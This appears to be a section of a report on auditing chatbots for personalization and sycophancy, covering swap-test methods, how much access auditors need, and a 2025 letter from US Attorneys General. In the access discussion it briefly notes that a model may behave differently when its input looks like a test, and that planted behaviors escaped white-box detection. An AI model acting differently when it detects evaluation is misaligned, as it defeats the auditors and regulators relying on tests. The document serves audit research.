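- It waited 11 minutes between queries, because Google's results could reflect the previous search. After a search for "hawaii", a search for a clothing chain from Boston also returned its shops in Hawaii.

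Before these experiments with invented accounts, the researchers recruited 300 real users and compared their results with those of fresh accounts. Real users' results differed from a fresh account's more often than two fresh accounts' results differed from each other, by an average of 11.7 percentage points on Google and 15.8 on Bing. But in the later experiments, which varied one feature at a time, only being logged in and the location of the IP address had a measurable effect. Age, gender and search history had no effect that could be distinguished from noise.

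An audit that used only invented accounts could therefore have missed much of what real users experienced, because an invented account contains only what the auditor thought to put in it. Most of the personalization on Google seemed to reflect location, even though the real users' searches all reached Google through the researchers' own server. Google apparently had another source for where these people lived. Invented accounts could cause the same problem in an audit of a chatbot that has years of a user's conversations in its memory.

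The duplicate account would work for chatbots too. An auditor could create two identical accounts for a woman and one for a man, ask all three the same question at the same time, and check whether the man's answers differ from the woman's by more than the answers from her two accounts differ from each other. Memory makes this harder than it was for search, because each test question may become part of the account's history and affect later answers, and waiting 11 minutes wouldn't prevent this. The auditor would need fresh copies of the accounts for each question, which are difficult to make without the company's help.

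Updates to a system limit how long any result stays valid. Hannák and colleagues warn that their findings may hold only briefly and recommend repeating the measurements. A certificate for a chatbot should name the version of each component, including the memory system and the hidden instructions, and expire when any of them changes.

### How much access auditors need

Everything so far, apart from checking what the model received, requires only black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an audit needs at least this level of access. The main advantage of black-box access is that it shows how the system behaves in practice, whatever its inner workings.

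*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that queries are useful but can't support strong assurances. A finite number of queries covers a tiny part of the possible inputs. An outsider also can't study components separately, such as a filter that changes the model's output. A developer who knows the test questions could fix those answers without fixing the underlying problem. A model may also behave differently when its input looks like a test.

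One of their examples concerns sycophancy toward conservative or liberal users. If a classifier couldn't predict from the model's internal representations which of the two a user had claimed to be, they argue, this would be stronger evidence against sycophancy than any set of sample answers. That is true if the classifier can detect the information in whatever form the model stores it, but a weak probe may miss it. Models also usually retain what a user has plainly stated, so even a model that never used the information would probably fail the test.

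White-box methods can't yet replace a statistical bound, because no one has measured how often they miss tailoring, and in trials they missed many of the planted behaviors. They are more useful for finding problems that the auditor can then confirm with swap tests.

Outside-the-box access, as Casper and colleagues call it, may be more valuable for certifying a product. It includes source code, documentation, training data, deployment details and internal test results. An auditor who could read the code that builds each prompt would know which personal details can enter it and by which route. If the code never passes on the user's age, the auditor can rule out that route without querying the model.

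Developers worry that auditors could leak trade secrets or the model's weights, which others might then misuse. Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of protection. Auditors could prepare their analyses on a mock version of the model, then run them on the real one through an interface that never releases the weights. They could work at the company's offices, as inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Contracts and professional rules could also bind them to secrecy, as in financial auditing. The interfaces need further research, because some combinations of apparently harmless outputs could let someone reconstruct the weights.

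Developers may also refuse access for reasons other than security, since a thorough audit might reveal flaws that damage a company's reputation or expose it to lawsuits. Casper and colleagues also report that when Google lobbied the European Union in 2021, it said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. They warn that a superficial audit can be worse than none if it gives the public or regulators unjustified confidence. At a minimum, a certificate should state what access the auditor had.

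### What officials have asked for

In December 2025, US state officials demanded tests for one kind of tailoring. The Attorneys General (2025) wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, expressing concern about "sycophantic and delusional outputs" and listing 16 changes. The coalition asked the companies to commit to the changes by January 16, 2026, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025).

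The letter asks companies to run "reasonable and appropriate safety tests" for harmful sycophantic outputs and publish the results before releasing a model. It also asks for independent audits that state and federal regulators can review. It says academics and civil society groups should be able to evaluate systems before release and publish their findings without the company's approval. But the letter sets no margin, error rate or minimum number of prompts, so a company could meet the request for testing with an audit far too small to support a certificate.

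The Attorneys General's 16 demands don't include a test of whether answers depend on who the user is. One demand is that chatbots tailor conversations to the user's age, so that young children don't see the same violent and sexual content as adults. A chatbot certified as free of all personalization would violate that demand. A workable certificate would have to list which details may affect an answer and for what purposes, then limit the effect of all other details.

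The letter is a request, though it warns that companies without adequate safeguards may be breaking existing state laws. It cites laws on matters such as defective products, deceptive practices and the protection of children online, but doesn't describe any of them as requiring a test of non-personalization. Another law might. Casper and colleagues mention a related requirement, New York City's rule that automated hiring tools undergo bias audits, but it protects job applicants rather than a chatbot's users.
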